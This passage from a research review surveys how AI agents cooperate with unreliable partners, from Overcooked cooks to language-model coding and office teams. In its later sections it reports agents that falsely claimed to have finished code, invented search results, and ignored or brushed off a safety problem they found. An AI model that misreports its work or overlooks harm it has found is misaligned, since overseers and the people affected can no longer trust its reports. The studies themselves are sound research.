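The method had further trouble with human players, who seldom followed the single plan that the agent expected. Tisnikar and colleagues tested it on 225 games by 15 people, then changed it to compare each skill list with up to 50 plans. This lowered the error from 0.49 to 0.29 for people who couldn't handle vegetables and from 0.46 to 0.27 for those who couldn't handle plates or deliver. But each group lacked three of the ten skills, so an agent that assumed its partner could do everything would have an error of about 0.3, only slightly worse than the new version.

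The method also assumes that the partner knows both agents' skills and can override the agent's mistakes. A partner that has broken down couldn't make these corrections, so the agent would have less to learn from.

### When each agent waits for the other

Partner pools can create a different form of dependence. If each partner in the pool sticks to one convention, a new agent does well by identifying its partner's convention and following it, and never has to propose one itself. Two agents trained this way may each wait for the other to lead.

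*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) reports this deadlock in a game called Task-Relay. Two agents build one object by applying tools to it, and only the agent holding the object can apply a tool. At each step, an agent can do nothing, apply its tool, hand over the object or start switching to another tool. Because switching takes time, the best teams have one agent prepare the next tool while the other works. The agents must also choose the same one of five ways to build the object. In the deadlock, both agents repeat actions that commit them to nothing.

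ConventionPlay tries to prevent this with a more varied pool:

1. Train agents in self-play and pair them all with one another.
2. Group agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group represents a convention.
3. Train followers that each learn to work with at least two conventions, but not all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both the original agents and the followers.

Some followers can switch to a better convention and others can't, so the final agent has to find out which kind its partner is. It does well by trying a valuable convention first, then adapting to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

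Sriraman and colleagues tested the result with newly trained followers, hand-written followers and partners that used a fixed convention. The hand-written followers never choose a method for building the object but help competently with any method they know. The table gives average scores in Task-Relay, out of a possible 100. Depending on the condition, the five methods were worth the same amount, partly different amounts or entirely different amounts.

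| Partners | Value of the five methods | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed convention | Same | 90.0 | 83.1 |
| Fixed convention | Partly different | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| Fixed convention | All different | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Trained followers | Same | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Trained followers | Partly different | 43.4 | 75.1 |
| Trained followers | All different | 14.5 | 53.7 |
| Hand-written followers | Same | 76.9 | 70.8 |
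| Hand-written followers | Partly different | 16.2 | 68.7 |
| Hand-written followers | All different | 24.8 | 58.6 |

(These are the results for the better of two ways to group the agents.)

With followers, ConventionPlay did much better than Fictitious Co-Play when some methods were worth more than others. When all methods were worth the same, Fictitious Co-Play did about as well or better, so agents trained with a pool don't always deadlock. Their results also varied widely between training runs. With trained followers and partly different values, the standard deviation across five runs was 36 points, so a developer who trained only one agent could have got a good result or a very poor one.

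Adding followers to the pool was not enough by itself. One comparison method trained agents with partners that had learned to follow every convention, and those agents scored less than 10 with trained followers in all three versions of the game. This supports the researchers' decision to limit what each follower can do, though the methods also differ in other ways.

Trying to lead also takes time. In a simpler game, most other methods adopted a fixed partner's convention within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues estimate that the delay lowers scores with fixed partners by at most 5 per cent when conventions differ in value. But in Task-Relay with partly different values, ConventionPlay scored 7 points, or almost 9 per cent, below the best alternative.

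### What a generalist gives up

A generalist that can work with many partners may gain less from any one of them. In tests with 12 new partners, for example, Li and colleagues compared TALENTS with an agent trained on the same kind of partner pool, but without dividing the partners into types.

| Layout | Agent trained with a pool | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 387.0 | 461.0 |
| Hallway | 231.7 | 688.5 |
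| Ring | 90.3 | 547.2 |
| Forced Coordination | 69.7 | 28.3 |

TALENTS did far better overall than the simpler agent but scored 59 per cent lower in Forced Coordination, where one cook must keep passing objects to the other. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent prepared for uncooperative partners may be less effective when each cook has a fixed role. If so, this caution is harmful in this kitchen because no fallback is possible. But TALENTS differs from the simpler agent in several ways, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it passed too few objects or the wrong ones.

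Biswas and colleagues' handoff counts are more direct evidence. Of the four agents that ignored most of their partner's help in Counter Circuit, three had trained with pools of partners. Their training methods were Fictitious Co-Play, hidden-utility self-play and Maximum Entropy Population, which rewards variety within the pool. These three agents scored near zero, which suggests that they had not learned to use handoffs or to complete the task without them.

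Rewarding handoffs directly can backfire. Sheng and Paleja found that agents passed objects back and forth to collect the bonus. A more promising approach is to let the agent find out whether it can rely on its partner. In the onion example, a cook that could do this would keep the full gain from reliable partners and still carry onions when its partner took none. The Coordination Ring agent did something similar when it chose a different pot for a less skilled partner. Such agents still need to train with both reliable and unreliable partners, or they may never learn that a handoff is worth trying.

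### Which methods have faced a failing partner

Most of these experiments tested agents with competent strangers, and even the hardest partners seldom stopped working altogether.

| Study | Hardest partners in the tests |
|---|---|
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Cooks that acted entirely at random |
| Tisnikar and colleagues | Cooks that permanently lacked certain skills |
| Wang and colleagues | Cooks rewarded for standing still |
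| Simmons and colleagues | Partners with delays and limited perception |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents saved early in training |
| Li and colleagues | Cooks with unusual preferences |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Competent followers that knew only some conventions |

The partner that acted entirely at random is the closest to a complete failure. But the average of 9.43 soups also includes partners that made almost no mistakes, so we can't tell from it how many soups the agent could make with a useless partner. Wang and colleagues also left out partners with which even the best response earned nothing. This is reasonable when measuring adaptation, but it excludes every case in which the agent can do nothing to make up for its partner.

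The switching tests always replaced one working partner with another. An agent could do well by learning to recognise several kinds of competent cook, without learning what to do when its partner stops for good. Zhao and colleagues' training with crashed teammates remains better evidence for that situation, although the teammates crashed at the start of the game rather than halfway through.

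## Language-model agents in cooperative games

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on a vast amount of text and can start playing a game from a written description of the rules. It doesn't need to practice with a partner first, so it can avoid becoming reliant on that partner's habits, but it may still act as if an unfamiliar partner had the same habits it does.

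Language models can play cooperative games in two ways. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then chooses one action, so the model has to run again at every step. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program that plays the game without running the model again. The program covers both roles, so researchers can let it play with itself or, as in cross-play, pair its code for one role with the code for the other role from a separate run.

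### A signal that both players must read the same way

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of agent in small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal behind a wall, and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. Alice can signal to Bob by turning on a light or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove the wall, which takes 5 points from the pair. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can end it for 0.5.

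If Bob guesses on the basis of the light, and q is the chance that he reads it as Alice intended, the average payoffs are:

signal: 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

remove the wall: 10 − 5 = 5

Signalling is therefore better only if q is above 75 per cent. "Light on" could just as well mean cat or dog, so two strangers who each pick a code at random will match half the time and earn zero on average. Removing the wall is like carrying the onion in the earlier example, because it earns less than a successful signal but doesn't depend on a shared convention.

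In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but then chose "light on" for cat, saying this was the usual order. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. Hayler and colleagues found that models often identified the safe option but tended to avoid it because it lowered the payoff, and then described an arbitrary code as the natural one.

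Most of the models in the study belong to the same generation as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points in Cat and Dog as a text agent playing with a copy of itself, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Both would have scored higher by always removing the wall.

GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. Without this instruction, it removed the wall in about 75 per cent of its turns as Alice. With it, the model removed the wall in only about 5 per cent and otherwise turned on the light, regardless of which animal it saw. It relied more on its partner but had no code that the partner could read.

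Newer models were not reliably more careful. Hayler and colleagues varied how much three newer models reasoned before acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the light as a signal in at least 89 per cent of its turns at every reasoning level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 always signalled at the lowest level but removed the wall 74 per cent of the time at the highest.

### What shared written principles change

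Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as a general training rule that developers could agree on in advance. Hayler and colleagues tried the same idea by giving every agent a short written instruction to avoid any signal that it could swap for an equally good one, and any division of roles that it could equally well reverse. The table shows how this instruction affected programs that five models wrote for Cat and Dog.

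| Partner | Average without principles | Average with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Another program by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Program by a different model | −0.51 | 4.46 |

With the principles, most programs removed the wall, so they scored lower when paired with their own other half and higher when paired with other programs' halves. Text agents followed the principles even more consistently. In a test with four models, every pairing scored 5 with the principles, though each pair played only five games. Examples of good teamwork from other games did not have the same effect.

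The same principles lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where Alice and Bob can learn what a signal means in the early rounds and use it for the rest. Without them, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 when playing with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both scored 50.0 because they gave up points for the safe option in every round. A rule that makes an agent independent of its partner's conventions can also prevent the two from forming a convention together.

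In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. A collapse takes 1,000 points off the score, and every turn takes off 1. The principles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score from −149.7 to −15.9, apparently by preventing collapses, but the share of games that took 20 turns or ended in a collapse rose from 14 to 30 per cent. Hayler and colleagues report that agents given the principles waited for each other to go first, much like the agents in Task-Relay that committed to nothing.

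### Programs that met strangers and kept their scores

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, published at the end of November 2026 by a team that shares members with Hayler's, reports much better results with newer models. Each model worked on its program for up to two hours in an ordinary coding tool, where it could run the program, study the result and revise the code.

The researchers asked each model to write a program that would score well with independently written partners, but the only official feedback came from games in which the program played with itself. They ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no contact between runs, then paired the programs.

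They used OvercookedV2, in which often only one cook can see the recipe. The table compares three models with the ordinary self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained. Each cell gives the score with an agent's own partner, then the score with agents from other runs.

| How the cooks share the recipe | Ordinary self-play | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
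| Button, simple layout | 154 / −55 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Button, ring layout | 164 / −12 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Code formed during play, simple | 145 / −81 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Code formed during play, wide | 194 / −30 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Ingredient in the pot, simple | 172 / 36 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Ingredient in the pot, wide | 195 / 40 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

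In the simple layout where cooks must form a code during play, ordinary agents scored 145 points with their own partners but −81 with strangers, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172. In the simple button layout, Fable's programs scored 20 points less with their own partners than ordinary agents did. Fable's programs incurred the penalty for pressing the button, which ordinary agents avoided by using private codes, but their scores did not drop when the partner changed.

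Other results were worse. In the wide layout where cooks form a code during play, Claude Opus 5's programs lost 43 per cent of their score, from 209 to 120. Scores for programs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, fell from 54 to 8 in the simple version of this task and from 67 to 4 in the wide one. These scores are averages over only six programs per model.

Programs written by different models also worked together, and in every layout tested they outscored agents from separate training runs of the best earlier method. The programs may be more alike than these pairings suggest, because language models learn from overlapping text and may form similar ideas about what a signal should mean. Memory of the benchmark is a weaker explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and Fable's programs kept most of their score in two new ones, falling from 76 to 64 and from 80 to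 75. Ordinary self-play agents fell from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36 in the same two layouts.

In Hanabi, Fable's programs played with a less familiar partner, a bot that a community of players wrote to follow their published conventions. The programs averaged 14.87 points with it, compared with 3.96 for agents trained by one standard form of self-play. When the model could read the conventions before writing its program, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. Reading the conventions made no clear difference with two other bots, which had learned from recorded human games instead.

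### Fallbacks in the code

The researchers published extracts from some of the programs, and many of them contain something like the timed fallback in the onion example.

| Program by | What the cook expects of its partner | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | To add the last ingredient, which it is carrying | Stops waiting once the pot has not changed for six steps |
| GPT-6 Astra | To respond to an ingredient held up as a signal | Goes to press the recipe button after 28 to 40 steps without visible activity |
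| GPT-6 Astra | To use the ingredients it was last seen carrying | Stops counting on them after 20 steps without seeing the partner |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | To understand markers on the counter | Tries another pattern if the pot stays empty for 20 steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | To start the soup, since only the partner sees the recipe | Cooks alone after a long period of inactivity |

Other extracts divide the work according to the kitchen's layout. In the simple demonstration kitchen, for example, the cook on the left can see the recipe and puts the first ingredient in the pot. The cook on the right sees that ingredient, fetches more of the same kind and serves the soup. Both cooks run the same code and work out their roles from where they stand, so neither has to guess which role the other has chosen.

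Some programs also record how the partner interprets signals. In one, the cook that knows the recipe places a marker and watches which ingredient its partner adds. It repeats markers that worked and discards what it has learned if the partner starts responding to them differently. In another, the cook that can't see the recipe considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't signalling at all.

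Self-play agents rarely get to practise a fallback, but a language model can write code for one even if the situation has never occurred in its test games. That code may never have run, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed until a partner fails.

None of the study's official tests used a partner that stops working or makes deliberate mistakes. Fable ran a few such trials itself while writing a program for the simple layout where cooks form a code during play. It paired the program with partners it had written to move at half speed. These pairs scored 102 to 104 points, compared with 180 when the program played with itself, though some of this loss was unavoidable.

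Fable also tried a partner that never signals. It limited the program to two guessed deliveries when no signal came, and the pair then averaged −3.8, so the cook lost little but gained nothing. The same limit reduced the score with one working partner from 165 to 153. The fallback in the onion example also made results worse when the partner was reliable. Fable designed all these partners, so they are a weak substitute for an independent test of failure.

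### Why the two studies disagree

Model generation, the chance to revise and the choice of game could all explain why programs failed in one study and succeeded in the other. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* provides some evidence on the first two, because the researchers also had three models write a program in a single attempt, as Hayler and colleagues did. Averaged over the six OvercookedV2 layouts in the table above, the published scores with strangers are:

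| Model | Single attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 170 |

(One very bad result, −346 in the ring layout, pulls down Luna's average for a single attempt.)

Model strength and revision both matter. GPT-6 Astra did better in a single attempt than Luna did after revision, so a strong model can write a fairly robust program without feedback. Revision added 63 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 18 for Astra, and it didn't always help. In the wide layout where cooks form a code during play, Astra's programs averaged 185 with strangers when written in a single attempt and 177 after revision.

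The difference in the games' length probably matters too. Cat and Dog lasts one round, so Alice can't correct a misunderstanding. An OvercookedV2 game gives the cooks many chances to see what a signal led to and try another. In Hayler and colleagues' ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost twice what the safe option would have earned, but it scored below zero in the single-round version. Repetition alone was not enough for programs written in one attempt, however. When programs by different models played the ten-round game, they averaged 25 points, half the value of the safe option.

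Neither study tested GPT-5.2 in OvercookedV2 or the newer models' revised programs in Cat and Dog, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol's programs for Cat and Dog after two hours of revision would be especially useful, because the model nearly always relied on the light as a text agent, yet its revised kitchen programs worked well with unfamiliar partners.

The effect of a model's ability also depends on the goal it is given. When the researchers asked for the highest possible score with the program's own partner, more capable models scored higher but had a larger gap between their scores with their own partners and with strangers. More capable models did better with strangers when the researchers asked for programs that would suit unfamiliar partners.

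### Kitchens where the cooks must pass things

OvercookedV2 mainly tests whether one cook can tell the other what to make. Other benchmarks also require language models to hand over objects. Collab-Overcooked (Sun et al., 2025) gives two agents separate resources and different knowledge, so they have to talk and exchange items to complete a dish. It assesses how the agents work together as well as the result.

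*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both cooks. In a separate call for each cook, the model looks at a picture of the kitchen and chooses that cook's next job, such as chopping at a certain square. The game engine moves the cooks. There are 20 kitchens with four orders each. In three of the kitchens, the cooks work in separate areas and must pass ingredients or plates across a counter.

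GPT-6 Astra, the best of five models, completed 35.0 per cent of all orders. A simple hand-written program completed 21.3 per cent, even though it had the exact location of everything. In the three kitchens that required handoffs, Astra completed 58 per cent of orders and the program 8 per cent, partly because the program gave counter transfers its lowest priority.

Mandatory handoffs were therefore not Astra's main difficulty. Its higher completion rate in those kitchens is based on very few games, because it played each kitchen once and its 58 per cent was only seven of 12 orders. Many of its failures elsewhere may have had little to do with teamwork, since about 15 per cent of its commands named an impossible action or the wrong square. The four other models made such errors in about 24 to 50 per cent of their commands.

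The results also provide little evidence about reliance on an independent partner. Each call gives the model the other cook's current action, destination and claimed stations, and the same model also chooses that cook's next job. The setup is therefore closer to one planner controlling two cooks than to two cooks who must guess each other's intentions. Jiao and colleagues describe it as a test of planning and scheduling, and no cook in it breaks down or refuses a handoff.

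### When both partners are copies of one model

Two copies of a model can interfere with each other if neither can see what the other is about to do. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of one language model choose targets simultaneously, without exchanging messages. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if all agents chose the same one.

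When the two agents needed to divide the targets, they kept choosing the same one. With no randomness in the model's output, they completed none of these games, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Adding randomness sometimes led them to different targets, but it also separated them in games where they needed to meet.

Yuan and colleagues also asked each agent to predict its partner's choice before making its own. The predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate when the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30 per cent accurate when they had to choose different ones. A copy that reasons the same way will also try to avoid its partner, so both may switch to the same new target.

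The researchers' remedy is to have each agent work out from the shared scene how the whole team should divide the work, then take the part its label suggests. In their test, agents using this method succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that predicted their partners. In Overcooked, the method raised a normalised measure of output by about 18 per cent. It still relies on all agents arriving at the same division, which is easier for copies of one model than for agents that reason differently.

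### Models that do well alone and worse in pairs

Language models can usually talk to each other, which should make it easier to agree on a plan. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but they had to agree on every move.

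The researchers also gave a single model both incomplete maps, to separate the difficulty of combining the maps from that of working with a partner. Many models solved the mazes well alone, but nearly all did worse when paired with copies of themselves. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to have the largest drop in performance.

Some failures came from simple conventions, such as the order of coordinates. In one game, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mistake at first because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. The agents could have agreed on the order beforehand, but they would have had to realise that they needed to.

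The agent that spoke first strongly influenced how well the pair did. Davidson and colleagues scored each game by the share of the route that the pair completed, with 1 for a perfect solution. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening message, o3 typically defined a coordinate system, stated where the route started and asked for the missing information. When the weaker model began, o3 partly copied its looser style.

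A good partner could also correct the other agent's mistakes. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a legal move. Its partner, Grok 3 mini, recognised the confusion, restated what each of them could see and asked whether they now agreed. Grok 3 mini scored nearly as well with weaker partners as with a copy of itself, and this seems to be partly because it challenged incorrect moves.

The researchers then replaced a partner partway through the conversation. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model took over, the two weak models did much better than they had without that message. When two weak models began and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the pair had already talked. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at noticing a confused start. But the order in which the models took part mattered even when the models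 were the same, because a newcomer has to continue from whatever understanding the first two agents have reached.

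## Language-model teams that divide up work

When language-model agents divide up office or coding work, they usually hand over facts, documents or code. These are harder to check than whether a cook has put an onion on the counter, because a fact can arrive on time and still be wrong, and code that looks finished can break another agent's code.

Most of these agents have not trained together. A developer typically runs several copies of an existing model and gives each a role, such as manager or tester. An agent relies on the others because its instructions tell it to, or because only they can open certain files. Private habits learned in self-play therefore can't explain its failures, which the developer may be able to fix by rewriting the instructions.

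### Colleagues who answer badly or not at all

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested what a model does when another agent gives it a useless answer. Their benchmark, UnCoBench, has 1,000 tasks in which a main agent must decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions and, if one does, calculate a number. The main agent has to ask other agents for the facts because they hold them in private records.

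In one task, a committee is choosing a mine director. Candidates need, among other things, at least 12 years of underground experience and a background clearance from March 2026. Only Marcus Vance qualifies, so the right answer is to appoint him, with a relocation package of 60,000 Australian dollars.

Every task has four versions. In the reliable version, all colleagues give correct and complete answers. In the other three, one colleague fails the first time it is asked. It may answer about the wrong context, such as reporting that Vance failed the April check when the main agent needs the March result. It may be too vague, such as giving "between 5 and 30 years" of experience. Or it may overlook the request and not reply. The main agent can still get the right fact by asking again. It has no other fallback, since a program checked that the task cannot be answered with certainty without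 this colleague's facts.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of them solved.

| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Too vague | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
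| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (Meta) | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |

All 13 models did worse when an answer had the wrong context, by between 6.0 and 78.8 percentage points. A missing reply lowered scores by at most 3.3 points for every model except Muse-Glimmer-30B. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score almost equally well with reliable colleagues, but that score is a poor guide to what they do when a colleague fails, just as a self-play score is in Overcooked.

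### Why silence is easier to notice than a wrong answer

An agent that gets no reply can't finish its calculation, so it has a reason to ask again. A wrong answer lets it finish and reach a plausible conclusion, unless it compares the reply with the question. In the mining example, the reply explicitly refers to April, so the main agent needs no outside knowledge to spot the problem.

When an answer had the wrong context, Claude Opus 5 followed it up in 90.8 per cent of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 13.3 per cent. Each figure is within 2 points of that model's accuracy, which suggests the models failed mainly because they didn't ask again. However, the match is partly coincidental. Only 78.5 per cent of Opus's runs and 7.3 per cent of DeepSeek's clearly show the model recovering the right fact and then answering correctly.

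Huang and colleagues also gave six models increasingly specific hints after the faulty reply. With wrong-context answers, four came close to their reliable scores once a hint told them what to do. The other two, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, stayed far below theirs, so they also had trouble carrying out the correction or using the new fact.

A general warning hardly helped, which suggests that an agent needs a reason to doubt a particular reply. When the researchers told four models in advance that some colleagues might be unreliable, the models' accuracy with one faulty colleague changed by at most 2.2 points.

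GPT-5.6 Sol still lost time when a colleague didn't reply, taking an average of 4.97 rounds compared with 2.18 when all colleagues were reliable. It spent about half of the extra rounds waiting without asking anyone anything, so part of the problem is deciding how long to wait. The test is easier than a real breakdown because the silent colleague can still answer a second request.

Several faults at once are much harder to handle. In a version where three colleagues each had a different fault, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.6 per cent of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six models, solved 45.2 per cent. If the faults had independent effects, Sol would be expected to solve about 34 per cent (0.458 × 0.770 × 0.974, the product of its scores for each fault) and Gemini about 65 per cent. Keeping track of several problems therefore seems to add its own difficulty.

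### Coding partners that break their promises

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on coding tasks that, unlike those in UnCoBench, a single agent could do alone. Each of its 652 tasks, built from 12 open-source software libraries, consists of two new features that affect related code. Two agents write one feature each in separate workspaces. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code. They succeed if their changes merge and the result passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

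Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Preventing the agents from messaging each other made no significant difference to their success rate, although messages did reduce merge conflicts. The agents were better at agreeing who would edit which lines than at agreeing what the code should do. In one task, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

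Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why pairs did so badly. In 42 per cent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had built on this report, which it had no way to verify. As with a wrong-context answer, the handoff looked complete to the partner. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication broke down, for example when an agent never answered a direct question.

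Successful pairs made more specific agreements: they named exact files and line ranges, and both agents confirmed who would do what. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4 per cent of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent when it didn't. Agents that plan early may also be better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that an early plan prevents conflicts.

### What changed with newer models

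In a May 2026 report on the project's website (CooperBench, 2026), pairs of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 51 per cent of tasks and a single agent passed 56 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But these pairs also shared a code repository, so each agent could look at its partner's code.

The shared repository may explain more of the improvement than the newer model does. A companion CooperBench report compares different arrangements on the same 50 tasks. Pairs that could only send messages still passed only 13, about half the 24 that a single agent passed. Pairs with a shared repository passed 28.

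Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32 per cent of the GPT-5.5 tasks, both agents submitted identical code. According to the May report, this happened when each agent copied the other's changes, leaving the pair with only one of the two features.

Teams in which one agent led did best, passing 61 per cent of their tasks. The lead wrote its own feature, then added its partner's and tested the two together. The typical task took 4 minutes 23 seconds, against 3 minutes 26 seconds for the pairs with a shared repository, because the lead kept working after its partner had finished. These teams also depended heavily on the lead. In 87 per cent of their failures, the combined code was so broken that the tests could not run.

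In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made agents' agreements harder to break by using software to enforce rules that the agents proposed and the team adopted, such as requiring a review before anyone merges a change to a shared interface. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent passed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a pair with enforced rules 28. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If they are right, scores on the full set understate what both single agents and pairs can do.

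Rules of this kind can also help when the members of a team change. Du and colleagues gave a new software project to new agents that had no memory of the earlier team's work. The agents' programs scored 25.4 per cent for correct behaviour when the agents inherited no rules, 34.6 per cent when they could read the earlier team's rules, and 41.2 per cent when the software also enforced those rules. The new agents could use the earlier team's conventions because these were written down, whereas a self-play agent's conventions are hidden in its network.

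### When each agent leaves the checking to others

A team can also fail even when every agent delivers its part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one manager and eight coders, in *Aligning AI Teams*. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. The researchers used the share of cases caught as the safety score.

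Teams scored below single agents with all five models tested. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's teams will be safe on one task because they were safe on another.

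Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they discovered less often that it was missing cases. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored the problem, argued that it didn't matter or said that another agent should deal with it. The agents were partly following instructions, since each coder had been given only one part of the program.

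A statistical analysis supports this explanation in the sepsis task. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs with the same record of testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it, the difference was 3.9 points. In the news task, however, these behaviours accounted for 16 per cent of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the sepsis analysis can't prove that less checking caused the lower scores.

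They also tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

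The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Having this lead nearly eliminated the problem in the sepsis task but hardly helped in the news task. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable change across both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems.

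A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program, since a program could catch every case by treating every patient, at a cost of $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues use a single agent as their standard, so their results show how dividing the work changes a model's choices, but not which choice is right. They tested only Claude models.

Adding agents to a team can also reduce the share that act. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave teams a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results for the Claude teams at every size. But every agent except the lead served a different user, so some may have held back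 because their interests conflicted, which can't happen in a fully cooperative team.

### What records of failed runs can show

The tests so far create a known difficulty and measure its effect. Researchers can also study runs in which a team failed without a planted fault. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue that divides such failures into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Its more specific labels include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification, and verifying a result incorrectly.

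These labels describe how a failure looked, which may reveal little about how it began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs from two public collections back to the first fault that caused the failure. The 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" had begun in five different ways, including invented facts, misread observations and garbled handoffs, and a developer would need a different check for each.

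The first fault typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 42 per cent of runs, the first fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26 per cent, an agent invented something, such as the result of a search it had never made. Agents often passed the mistake to another agent, which then acted on it. In ten runs, the manager agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task, and the team never saw the original.

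The agents often had what they needed to notice the mistake. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted it before the run ended, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway.

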